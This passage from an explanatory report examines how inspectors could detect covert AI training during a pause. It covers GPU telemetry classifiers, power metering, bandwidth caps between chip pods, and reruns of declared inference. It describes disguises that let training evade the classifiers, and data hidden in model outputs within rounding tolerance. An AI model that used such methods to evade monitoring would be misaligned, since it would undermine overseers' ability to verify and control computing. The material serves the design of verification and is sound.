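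The measured power draws of training, inference and other computing overlap. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) found that serving a language model usually draws well below a chip's power limit, because generating text depends mainly on memory. In *The 1/W Law* (2026), a curve fitted to H100 measurements rises from 300 to 600 watts as the chip handles more requests together, against a limit of 700. Eight-chip H100 servers averaged at most 76 per cent of their rated power while training, according to *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025). Vercellino and colleagues reached 696 watts per chip with a stress test unrelated to AI, and they expect inference on large prepared batches to run near the limit too. A chip drawing 600 watts could therefore be training a model, serving one to customers or running a program unrelated to AI.

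The amount of arithmetic a chip performs for each byte it moves is no better a test. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 set-ups that involved no training, and 101 fell within the range typical of training.

Measuring total energy over a longer period can't rule out hidden work either, because the energy an operation uses varies with the number format and the values being multiplied. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work an inspector could miss with only an energy total and a truthful account of the declared work. Using measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, they put the worst case at 1.16 times the most work the machine could do in that period in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because chips run some formats faster than others. It is an upper bound, which a real operator might not be able to reach.

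### A classifier built on nine readings

Rahman and Tajdari therefore combined power with eight other readings: chip utilisation, memory utilisation, memory used, temperature, processor and memory clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the chip's connection to its host computer. Nvidia's standard management software already reports all nine. Sampling them once a second doesn't measurably slow the chip, and they reveal nothing about the model's weights, the training data or customers' prompts.

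The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. They report 162 different workloads, although the categories in their table add up to 149. Training made up 867 of the runs, including 421 that they disguised as something else. Another 352 runs were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulation, rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

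Their software cuts the readings into windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculates 166 features for each one, including average power, how much the power varies, and whether a pattern repeats at regular intervals. A random forest, here a collection of 400 decision trees, then classifies the window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and votes on whether the window shows training. Each is built from a different random sample of the data, so the trees' mistakes partly cancel out.

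Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on runs it had not learned from. Its accuracy was 98.2 per cent. It flagged 98.9 per cent of training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other windows (its false-positive rate). Five-second windows worked almost as well as 30-second ones.

The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When trained on eight of the nine GPU models, it was at least 99.4 per cent accurate on the ninth. But versions trained on a single consumer GPU were often right less than half the time on data-centre chips. Inspectors would need sample recordings from a wide range of hardware before they could rely on the classifier.

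The researchers describe a two-stage version for practical use. The first stage uses all the features to separate AI from other work. The second separates training from inference by how the readings change over time, ignoring the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, which depend on the chip and the model. This design is sensible given how much the power ranges overlap, but it fits poorly with the claim that energy use will always reveal training.

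### Training in disguise

Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of disguise over five rounds and retrained the classifier after each round. Once trained on examples of a disguise, the classifier recognised it every time. They also tested the classifier on each family after leaving that family out of its training data, which is closer to what inspectors would face when somebody invents a new disguise.

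The classifier recognised an average of 95.2 per cent of these unfamiliar disguises when their designers had no access to it, although the rate for one family was only 59 per cent. When the designers knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked, the rate fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. Before retraining, some of these disguises had escaped that earlier version up to 94 per cent of the time.

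The researchers published their classifier and invited others to attack it. An inspectorate would have to keep its own version secret and retrain it often. It would also need a way to collect examples of new ways to disguise training, because cheaters would not volunteer them.

Disguising training can also slow it down. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* found that four disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent in tests on an H200. At 69 per cent, an operator would need more than three times as much chip time to train on the same data. That might not deter someone with many chips and several years, but it would make a frontier-sized run much harder to finish before inspectors noticed.

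### Why most alarms could be false

In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, 97.4 per cent of the classifier's alarms were correct. But the error rates imply that slightly more than half of the test windows contained training. In a facility that has agreed not to train, very few windows should contain training, so a much larger share of the alarms would be false.

Suppose that 1 per cent of windows contain training. Out of 10,000 windows, the classifier would produce these alarms:

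| What the chip is doing | Windows | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 100 | 99 |
| Other work | 9,900 | 303 |
| Total | 10,000 | 402 |

Only 99 of the 402 alarms, about a quarter, are true. If one window in a thousand contained training, about 3 per cent of alarms would be true. If 1 per cent of windows contained training but a good disguise cut the detection rate to 43 per cent, about one in eight alarms would be true.

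The number of alarms is an even bigger problem. Each chip produces 2,880 windows of 30 seconds a day. A chip never used for training would still raise about 88 false alarms a day, and a hall of 100,000 such chips would raise 8.8 million. Inspectors couldn't investigate them all. They also couldn't switch off every chip that raised one, because if the errors fell at random, about 98 per cent of chips not used for training would raise at least one within an hour.

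The classifier gives a probability of training, so inspectors could require a higher probability before it raises an alarm. This would reduce false alarms but miss more real training. A better approach is to wait for repeated alarms from the same chip or job.

### What repeated observation can fix

Suppose inspectors check 20 windows, which takes ten minutes, and flag a chip only if at least five raise alarms. If the errors are independent, meaning that one error doesn't make another more likely, they would flag a chip that isn't training about once in 3,500 tries. They would flag a chip that is training 97 per cent of the time if it had a 43 per cent chance of raising an alarm in each window. If 100 of the 10,000 chips in a hall were training covertly, inspectors would flag about 97 of them, along with about three chips that weren't training.

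But repeating this check every ten minutes would flag about 4 per cent of innocent chips each day. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use a test that avoids this problem. It searches for the rhythm of training in simulated readings from a building's power meter. For each five-minute window, it estimates *p*, the share of harmless windows that look at least as much like training, and calculates:

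evidence = 1 ÷ (2 × √*p*)

The test multiplies the results from successive windows and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A typical harmless window, with a *p* of 0.5, multiplies the product by about 0.7, while a suspicious one, with a *p* of 0.01, multiplies it by 5. Five suspicious windows in a row are therefore enough to raise the alarm. If harmless windows are independent, the chance of a false alarm stays below 1 in 1,000 however long inspectors watch.

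In the simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in a single window, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The most effective disguise hid up to 73 per cent of windows, but only 13 per cent of training runs over a whole day. In a small training experiment, training with this disguise needed 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result, though the increase could be different for a frontier model.

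More observation doesn't help when the same cause produces repeated errors. Suppose the 3.06 per cent false-positive rate in the earlier example came from a small group of harmless jobs that looked like training in every window. The ten-minute rule would flag them all, and about three-quarters of the flags would again be false, even after a month of observation. Rahman and Tajdari took many overlapping windows from each run, so inspectors can't tell from the overall rate how much the errors cluster in particular runs.

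Kimpson and colleagues suggest that persistent false alarms could come from servers that only read prompts, inference on large prepared batches, and oscillations from a chip's own power management. Their test would also miss some training runs however long it continued, because the evidence did not build up over time in 25 of the 200 runs that used the most effective disguise.

Inspectors could reduce false alarms by first recording a facility's readings while they knew it was doing only permitted work, then using those readings to set its alarm threshold. If one job kept raising alarms, they could check it against other evidence, such as the operator's logs or a rerun of some of the work. That evidence is likely to go wrong for different reasons, whereas another 1,000 windows of the same readings might repeat the original mistake.

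### Workloads the tests leave uncertain

Rahman and Tajdari used servers with at most eight chips, far fewer than the 100,000 or more that probably trained GPT-6 Astra. Larger training runs may be easier to recognise, because the chips have to exchange gradients. Their classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of the disguised training spread over several chips, even when it had not seen that type of disguise before. But the largest models also need many chips to answer a request, so data moving between chips doesn't always mean training. Limits on that traffic could make large covert runs impractical even if the classifier failed to recognise them.

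The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't test servers handling many users at once. This is a serious gap, because many chips in monitored facilities would be used this way, and the 3.06 per cent false-positive rate may not apply to them. The tests also covered only Nvidia chips released since 2020, not Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium or Huawei's chips.

Reinforcement learning is harder to assess because the workloads named in the study don't include it and its rollouts are ordinary inference. If the same chips alternate between rollouts and weight updates, only the updates are likely to look like training, and a short check could miss them. If the updates happen in another building, even a perfect classifier would label the rollouts as inference. Regular deliveries of new weights might leave a pattern in the readings, but the study doesn't test for one.

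A facility may also have permission to train small models. The classifier could recognise such a run, but it can't show whether the run is legal, how many FLOP it has used or which model it is changing. Inspectors would have to compare its alarms with a schedule of approved runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the signatures of training and inference may become more alike, so inspectors would also need to retest the classifier as AI methods changed.

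### Getting readings an operator can't forge

The nine readings pass through software that the data centre's operator controls. A dishonest operator could invent numbers or replay readings recorded during permitted work, and a better classifier wouldn't help. This is less of a problem for cloud companies monitoring their own customers, because those customers don't control the underlying machines.

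Rahman and Tajdari set out three requirements for monitoring an operator that inspectors don't trust. The chip must provide the readings through a path that the operator can't alter. It must sign them with a key built into the hardware and protect them against replays. The monitoring software must prove that nobody has replaced it with a version that labels everything as inference. In their paper on power totals, Kimpson and colleagues say that tamper-resistant reading paths and the firmware to support them do not yet exist. Until they do, the 98.2 per cent figure doesn't apply to a hostile data centre.

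Power sensors can miss changes even when nobody has tampered with them. The A100's built-in power reading averages only 25 of every 100 milliseconds, according to *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), and *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) gives a similar warning about the H100. One reading per second is also too slow to track a power pattern that repeats about once a second. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, detection fell to 33 per cent at that rate, while two readings per second were enough. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier presumably did better at one reading per second because it also used memory, utilisation and slower changes in power.

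Inspectors could avoid relying on the operator's software by installing their own instruments. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* describes a current probe clamped around an H200's power cables. The probe took 10 million readings a second and, from five-second recordings, distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. But inspectors would need access to the servers and probably a continuous presence on site. The researchers also tested only one chip.

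A meter for the whole building would be much easier to install, but a steady reading from it wouldn't prove that nobody is training inside. Operators may smooth out the power swings that training causes for reasons unrelated to cheating, since large swings can damage equipment and destabilise the electricity grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing software completely removed the training pulses from one large cluster's power draw, and *EasyRider* proposes a power supply that would turn each rack's sudden swings into gradual changes. Where equipment such as a battery does the smoothing, inspectors could put their meter between it and the chips.

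*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) considers the harder case in which inspectors trust neither the host computer nor the chip. It proposes sending the chip puzzles at random times and timing its answers, which should be late if the chip is busy. One puzzle requires random data that the chip must keep in its fast memory, so moving the data elsewhere to make room for other work also causes a delay. On an Nvidia T4, a larger language model running at the same time delayed the answers more than a smaller one did.

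A late answer to one of these puzzles can suggest that a chip is busy, but it looks much the same whether the chip is training or serving customers. The puzzles would be most useful for checking chips that an operator has declared idle. Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as rough indicators of use, not proof. The puzzles also consume power and computing time, though sending them occasionally uses much less than running them continuously.

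WAVE, a 2026 system by Xu and colleagues, collects far more detail about each calculation but needs access to the chip's performance counters. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it identifies types of inference with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy, which is a different task from detecting training. Its profiling software adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes. Inspectors could use it to examine a short sample of suspicious work, but a data centre couldn't run it all day while serving customers.

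## Slowing the links between chips

Governments could also limit how much data passes between groups of AI chips. Conventional training of a large model needs fast links between those groups, while copies of a model serving customers exchange almost nothing. A cap on the traffic could therefore make large training runs very slow without stopping inference. Inspectors could install the cap in the network themselves, so they would not have to trust readings from the operator's software.

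### Why training needs fast links

To train a large model on thousands of chips, a developer usually makes many copies of it and gives each copy different text to learn from. At every step, the chips calculate a set of gradients for each copy, average the sets, and use the average to update every copy's weights. This keeps the copies identical, but each one has to send out a full set of gradients and receive the average every time.

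A model with a trillion weights has a trillion gradients. At two bytes each, a full set comes to 2 terabytes (TB), and the time to send it is:

time = size of the gradients ÷ speed of the link

The table assumes that each copy has one link to the others, a step takes 10 seconds to compute, and the chips compute and send data at the same time. Engineers often give network speeds in bits. A byte is eight bits, so 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) is about 3 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

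| Speed of the link | Example | Time to send 2 TB | Slowdown of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 GB/s | Eight fast data-centre links | 5 seconds | None |
| 25 Gbit/s | Draft treaty's threshold for linked servers | 11 minutes | 64-fold |
| 1 Gbit/s | Ordinary office cable | 4.4 hours | 1,600-fold |
| 100 KB/s | Strict cap for text inference | 231 days | 2 million-fold |

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. Scher and Thiergart calculated that a group of 128 H100s training one copy of it would have to send about 131 GB/s and receive the same amount. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports measurements of a similar order of magnitude from a Japanese cluster used to develop language models. Switches in one part of its network carried 45 GB/s to and from the servers at the peak of one large job. During another, they carried 255 to 627 GB/s, though some of that traffic came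 from a smaller job.

Copies of a model serving customers have no updates to average, because their weights don't change. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 128 H100s running Llama would need at most about 85 KB/s for text, 1.5 million times less than for training. Chips that share a single copy still exchange a lot of data, so a bandwidth cap has to apply between groups of chips, each large enough to hold a whole model.

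### How much traffic text needs

Google's figures give a rough idea of average use. In 2025 the company processed about 480 trillion tokens a month, and it had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents late that year. For a rack of 100 H100-equivalents, this gives:

480 trillion tokens ÷ 2.6 million seconds ÷ 3 million chips × 100 chips ≈ 6,000 tokens per second

A token of text is about four bytes, so the rack would need about 20 to 25 KB/s. An online version of this calculation gives 12 billion tokens per second for each rack, but that must be a misprint, because that much text would need about 48 GB/s.

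A busy rack needs far more bandwidth than the average because Google also uses its chips for training and other work, demand varies during the day, and newer chips read text much faster. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design published in August 2026, puts the top speed of a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips at about 450,000 tokens per second when it only reads prompts. That takes 1.8 MB/s, or 5 to 6 MB/s with encryption and formatting.

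A cap of 100 KB/s would allow four times Google's average but limit a busy GB200 rack to about one-eighteenth of its reading speed. Governments would have to raise the cap as chips improved, and each increase would make it easier to train across several racks.

### Images, agents and models that fill several racks

Images and video need much more capacity than text. A single video stream of 5 megabits per second takes 625 KB/s, more than six times a cap of 100 KB/s. Scher and Thiergart accept that low caps might rule out generating images, audio or video. They suggest restricting most groups of chips to text and letting a few handle larger files under closer supervision. Inspectors could also set a higher cap for incoming data than for outgoing, so that a model could read images but answer only in text.

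Lucid Computing estimates that a rack reading many images at full speed would need 30 to 60 MB/s. It proposes a cap of 1 Gbit/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, at least twice what that work would need. A link at that speed could carry about 200 of the video streams.

An AI agent working through a large collection of files might send a million tokens at once, which is about 4 MB of text. That would take 40 seconds to send at 100 KB/s, compared with a few hundredths of a second at 1 Gbit/s. The operator can usually keep the KV cache from earlier requests, so the agent sends only new text each time.

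The hardest case is a model too large for one rack, because each token then has to cross between racks as a long list of numbers. For a model that uses 16,384 numbers per token at two bytes each, the list is about 8,000 times larger than the token's text. Passing 100,000 tokens a second between racks would need about 26 Gbit/s. Some operators also read prompts on one set of chips and write answers on another, which means moving the KV cache between them. For Llama 3.1 405B, the cache for a 100,000-token prompt is about 52 gigabytes and would take seven minutes to cross a 1 Gbit/s link.

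Operators could avoid both problems if the rules allowed larger groups of chips with fast links inside each group. But a larger group can also train a larger model by itself. Whoever writes the rules would have to choose a group size large enough to serve existing models reasonably well, but not much larger.

### Removing cables and building pods

The simplest way to slow the traffic is to remove the fast cables between racks and leave the ordinary ones. Inspectors could check this by eye and monitor it with cameras. However, even ordinary network cables usually carry at least 1 Gbit/s, and Scher and Thiergart want a much lower cap.

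Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into pods of 128 H100s. The chips inside a pod would keep their fast links, but a special network device would limit traffic in and out to 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s), or 125 KB/s. They assumed that better training methods could cut the traffic for Llama 10,000-fold, to about 13 MB/s, and set the cap roughly 100 times lower than that, but above the 85 KB/s they estimated for inference. They describe these numbers as an illustration and expect the cap to change with training methods.

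Developers can also split a model's layers between pods, which then exchange intermediate results for each token as well as some gradients. The cap would slow this exchange too. Scher and Thiergart calculate that pods could exchange results for only 12.5 tokens per second, even with a model designed to keep those results small. Compressing the results 100-fold would raise the rate to 1,250 tokens per second, while Meta trained Llama at 2.6 million.

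At 1 Mbit/s, loading Llama into a pod would take about 75 days. The network device would therefore need a switch that restores the fast connection for short periods, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would have to supervise those periods, check the machines for hidden connections, and possibly enclose each pod in metal to block radio signals.

### Sending requests to random racks

Lucid Computing's design allows 1,000 times as much traffic as a 1 Mbit/s cap, but it also prevents racks from choosing where their traffic goes. Each pod is one GB200 rack, with enough memory to run a model of about 6 trillion weights. Racks can't contact one another directly, and a router sends every request to a randomly chosen rack. Training across racks usually requires one rack to send its results to a particular other rack. With at least 100 racks behind each router, most of those results would go to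 the wrong rack.

Memory limits training as well. The company considers a covert attempt to train a model with 60 trillion weights, which it takes to be ten times the size of the largest current models. Storing the weights, gradients and optimiser state would take at least 480 TB, which is the main memory of about 36 racks. The run would therefore depend on constant traffic through the capped links and random routers.

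Lucid Computing estimates that training such a model would take at least 350 times as many chip-hours as it would without the restrictions, and probably 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. At about the lower figure, a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy 10,000 racks for four years. The company values that chip time at $50 billion to $100 billion.

The company sells verification technology for AI chips, so it has a commercial interest in these estimates. It also used an AI research tool to produce them, and nobody has yet built the system or tried to defeat it. In the company's appendix, the multiple drops to about 140 if two unproven technical advances succeed, and could be as low as 25 unless auditors control which racks share a router. All the estimates also depend on the cap, and a cap of 10 Gbit/s would reduce the multiple of 350 to 35.

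Neither design prevents training inside a single pod. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 128 H100s could reach the draft treaty's post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP in nine days and its overall ceiling of 10^24 in about three months. A GB200 rack running at the speed Lucid Computing assumes would reach 10^24 in 40 days. Lucid Computing says its estimates don't cover fine-tuning, reinforcement learning inside one rack, or models small enough to train there.

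Traffic caps are therefore much better at stopping frontier-scale training than at enforcing the lower limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues. One pod of 128 H100s would need about 1,000 years to complete a training run of GPT-6 Astra's estimated size. The hospital group's nine-day job on 64 H100s would fit inside a pod and could run at normal speed once inspectors approved it.

### Training with less communication

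Researchers have spent several years looking for ways to train one model across data centres that are far apart. The best-known method is Google DeepMind's DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication" training). Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes. Companies have ordinary reasons to want this, since it lets them use spare chips in several places and keeps one broken machine from halting the whole training run.

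According to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), earlier work had trained models with up to 10 billion weights using as little as 1/500 of the usual communication. That work mostly measured how well the models predicted text rather than how they performed on practical tasks after fine-tuning.

Some small experiments have reduced communication further. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) describes a method that sent 6.7 gigabytes in total while training a language model on two machines. Conventional training sent about 200,000 gigabytes, almost 30,000 times as much. The new method's model had about 4 per cent higher perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. A developer may accept such a small loss, but results on two machines may not carry over to thousands.

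Google DeepMind has tested a newer version on larger models. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that the company trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods of keeping the copies in step. In a simulation with eight data centres, the required link speed fell from 198 to 0.84 Gbit/s, a factor of about 240.

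Model quality hardly fell. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens. It averaged 69.8 per cent on a set of text tests, compared with 70.1 for a conventionally trained model. In other runs, the method matched conventional training for models with up to 9 billion weights. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent breakdowns, the method kept the chips doing useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for a conventional system that could also continue with fewer chips.

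The 5-billion-weight run took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is enough to need approval under the draft treaty but only about 1/130,000 of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The method might work less well at Astra's scale, although Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues found that it compared better with conventional training as models grew. The 240-fold reduction in the simulation is well short of the 10,000-fold reduction that Scher and Thiergart allowed for when they chose their 1 Mbit/s cap. Their cap therefore leaves more margin for better training methods than Lucid Computing's, but it would also slow modern inference more.

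Traffic caps do less to limit training that uses low-communication methods. They also do less to limit reinforcement learning, which spends much of its time generating rollouts, a step that needs relatively little traffic between chips. A cap would work better alongside checks on what the chips compute and hold in memory.

The published results also show a weakness in the draft treaty's 25 Gbit/s threshold for linked servers, since links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s were enough to train one model across four locations. The draft's rule about chips that work together on a job would still cover such a run, but inspectors would need more than a list of cables to apply it.

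### Fitting the equipment and paying for slower service

Scher and Thiergart think engineers could develop and introduce their version of the cap in less than two years. Most of the technology exists, but the switch that allows occasional fast loading would probably need new hardware. Lucid Computing thinks its own design could be deployed quickly because it uses standard network equipment. That may be optimistic, since the company is still building a prototype.

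Installation would be a large job even if the equipment were ready. The 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 would form about 125,000 pods of 128. If crews fitted and inspected 500 pods a day, the work would take more than eight months, and the number of chips has grown considerably since 2025. Governments could start with the largest data centres, where covert frontier training would be most practical.

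The two sides would also have to trust the limiters. Lucid Computing suggests that each side could make its own limiter and connect the two in series, so all traffic passed through both. A limiter only has to count data, so it can work on encrypted traffic without revealing customers' prompts or a model's weights. This makes a traffic cap easier to accept than inspections that require access to either. But a government that left the agreement could reconnect the fast cables, and Scher and Thiergart regard this as a serious weakness if a pause has to last for decades.

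For ordinary text, a generous cap might barely affect customers. The random router could affect them much more, because an agent's next request would usually reach a rack that didn't have its KV cache. Suppose an agent sends 50 requests, starting with 20,000 tokens and adding 2,000 each time. A rack that kept the cache would read 118,000 tokens in total. If every request went to a new rack, the chips would read 3.45 million, about 29 times as many. Lucid Computing allows for the extra traffic when it sets the cap, but acknowledges that the effect of random routing on performance needs more research.

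Developers would also have to rebuild some of their software, because under Lucid Computing's design a model could no longer run code or open a website from inside its rack. It would send a request to a separate system, which would carry out the action and return the result through the router. Loading a model with 6 trillion 8-bit weights through the 1 Gbit/s cap would take about 13 hours, so operators could not quickly switch a rack between large models.

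Large scientific simulations would slow down more than inference. A climate model running on thousands of chips divides the atmosphere into regions, and the chips exchange values along the borders at every step. Under a strict cap on link speed, the chips would spend most of their time waiting for data. Halls used for this work would need to keep their fast links, and inspectors would need other ways to check that nobody was training an AI model there.

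## Checking declared work by rerunning it and accounting for all computing

Limits on the links between groups of chips don't show what happens inside each group. To find out, inspectors could require the operator to declare every job, then rerun a sample of the jobs themselves on machines they trust and compare the results. They would also have to check that the declared jobs account for nearly all the chips' capacity, because an operator could otherwise serve customers with most of a building's chips and secretly train a model on the rest. Only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include rerunning declared work.

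### From a customer's request to a rerun

Before serving customers, the operator declares the model's hash, the software version, the number format and the settings for choosing tokens. Inspectors could then check a request, such as the earlier one for a summary of a contract, in five steps:

1. The request enters the data centre through a network tap, a device on the cable that calculates a hash of everything passing through. Inspectors receive the hash, and the operator keeps the text.
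2. The chips write the summary. Software picks each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a seed that the operator has committed to in advance. The summary leaves through the tap, which hashes it as well.
3. Inspectors later choose some hashes at random. For each one, the operator sends the request, the answer and the seed to a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides have inspected and secured. If the text doesn't match the hash, the operator has changed it.
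4. The trusted cluster runs the declared model on the request and compares its tokens with the operator's.
5. If too many tokens differ, inspectors look for an innocent cause, such as a software update that the operator forgot to declare. They might repeat the rerun on another type of chip or examine the operator's logs.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a tap for data centres with 100,000 chips or more. It would hash the traffic, rewrite the parts of each network packet where an operator could hide data, and even out the packets' timing. They haven't built it, but they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

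The operator would have to store the text for as long as inspectors might ask for it. At Google's 2025 rate of 480 trillion tokens a month, the text would take up about 2 petabytes a month. Cankaya and colleagues note that chatbots often send each token separately, with about 200 bytes of packaging. If the operator had to store the packaging for every token, the total could reach 100 petabytes a month. It would probably be lower, because most of the tokens a company processes are probably input, which isn't sent this way.

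Rerunning takes much less computing than the original work. The trusted cluster already has the whole answer and can process it in parallel, like a prompt. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, report that chips typically do this three to five times as efficiently. Inspectors also need only a sample:

chance of catching a false record = 1 − (1 − share of records that are false)^(number of checks)

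If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, however much traffic the site handles. For a 70-billion-weight model and 2,000 tokens per request and answer, those checks would take one H100 about 15 minutes at half its peak 8-bit speed. If only 0.01 per cent were false, the same chance would require about 32,000 checks. These figures assume that a rerun always exposes a false record, but small differences between honest runs make false records harder to detect.

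### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

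A language model with billions of weights needs billions of such additions for each token. Their order can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is handling at the time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers gave a large Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the most likely token.

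Rounding changes the choice of token only when two tokens are nearly tied. But once one token differs, the model continues from different text, and the rest of the answer may have little in common with the original. The trusted cluster therefore reads the operator's text up to each position and works out which token it would have chosen next, rather than writing its own answer.

Karvonen and colleagues measure how far apart the two choices are. Much current software gives each possible token a score and picks the highest:

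score = the model's rating of the token + temperature × a random number from the seed

Suppose the trusted cluster gives "agreement" a score of 9.31 and "contract" 9.30, and the operator's answer says "contract". Rounding could easily explain the different word, because the gap is 0.01. If the operator's word had scored 4.10, the gap would be 5.21, and rounding would be a very unlikely cause.

To set a tolerance, verifiers run the declared model on hardware they trust, repeat the run, and record how much the outputs differ. They then choose a limit that accurately declared work rarely exceeds. A tighter limit leaves less room to disguise undeclared work but produces more false alarms. Allowing several types of chip also makes the results of accurately declared work vary more.

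Inspectors may be able to require exact matches instead of allowing a tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reported exact matches when the verifier knew the relevant conditions. Karvonen and colleagues agree that software can remove much of the variation on fixed hardware, but they expect to need statistical tests where providers use different chips and programs. An ordinary customer checking a cloud company can't require it to use approved software, but a treaty could require this of operators. Operators would then have to wait for approval whenever they found a faster way to serve a model.

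### How well the tests work

Karvonen and colleagues tested their method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using 2,000 prompts. For each model, they compared honest runs on different chips and software with runs they had deliberately altered. More than 98 per cent of tokens usually matched.

After 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect a model whose weights had been compressed from 16 bits to 4. Compressed weights take a quarter of the memory, so during a pause an operator who declared the full model could serve the compressed one on fewer chips and use the rest for something else. Detecting compression of only the KV cache was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For the 30-billion-weight model, the main version of the test did not reliably detect the smallest changes when the honest runs came from several chip types. It did when the verifier used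 the same hardware and software as the operator, so a trusted cluster should include some of every type of chip it checks.

An operator can also save fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. An earlier method, TOPLOC, records the largest values from the model's last layer. Karvonen and colleagues compress all the values into a shorter code, which detected 4-bit weights after two tokens. In their hardest test, it needed about 7 bytes per token to do as well as TOPLOC did with 32. A fingerprint shows only that the declared model processed some text, not that the model wrote it, so inspectors would still need to check how the software chose the tokens.

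Rinberg and colleagues used similar reruns to stop a thief from hiding a model's weights in its answers. Inspectors have a closely related problem, because undeclared work inside a monitored facility is useful only if its results get out. Rinberg and colleagues calculated that, for the same 30-billion-weight model, the information someone could hide within the tolerance was less than 0.5 per cent of the output. At that rate, a theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200. The paper gives the false-positive rate as below 1 per cent in its abstract but as 0.01 per cent in its list of contributions, a large difference for a service that produces billions of tokens.

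A later test suggests false alarms are a serious problem. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, reran honest answers from four models. Only 0.4 to 1.75 per cent of tokens differed, but 41 to 87 per cent of answers contained at least one difference. They raised an alarm whenever Rinberg and colleagues' rule labelled a token dangerous. Within 250 answers, this method flagged nearly every honest stream and completely missed one kind of hidden data. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens, so the result mainly shows that inspectors can't treat a single token as proof.

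Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead add up evidence across answers, much as Kimpson and colleagues did with power readings. Their test gives more weight to differences that rounding is unlikely to explain, and it keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent. It raised no false alarms on honest streams. When the attacker didn't know the seeds, the test caught every stream with hidden data, typically after 6 to 14 answers.

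However, an operator in a pause would know the seeds, and hidden data was much harder to detect in that case. The test missed some streams that hid a few hundredths of a bit in each token, and on one model it missed every stream up to 0.03 bits per token. Checking more than 250 answers might catch more streams, but not those that stay within the range of honest variation. The 1 per cent limit also holds only while prompts, model and software resemble those used to set up the test, so inspectors would have to recalibrate after a software update or a large change in what customers ask.

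### Rerunning an approved training run

Inspectors can check part of a training run too. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that saves hashes of intermediate results at set points during fine-tuning. The verifier picks a few layers and steps, reruns them in a protected part of a computer and compares the results. For the hospital group's nine-day run, inspectors could pick short stretches at random and check that the declared data and code produced the recorded changes in the weights.

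An operator could still mislead inspectors by designing the code or data to pass the rerun check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tests for such tricks among the unsolved research problems. Simulations raise the same problem.

Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace reruns, since they let a verifier confirm a calculation without repeating it, but they are far too slow at present. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,650 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, proving a 500-token summary would take about 15 days.

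### Showing that declared work fills the chips

Successful reruns show that the declared jobs are genuine, but they don't show what else the chips did. Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of everything the chips do and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation:

unaccounted share = 1 − (chip-hours the declared work needs ÷ chip-hours available)

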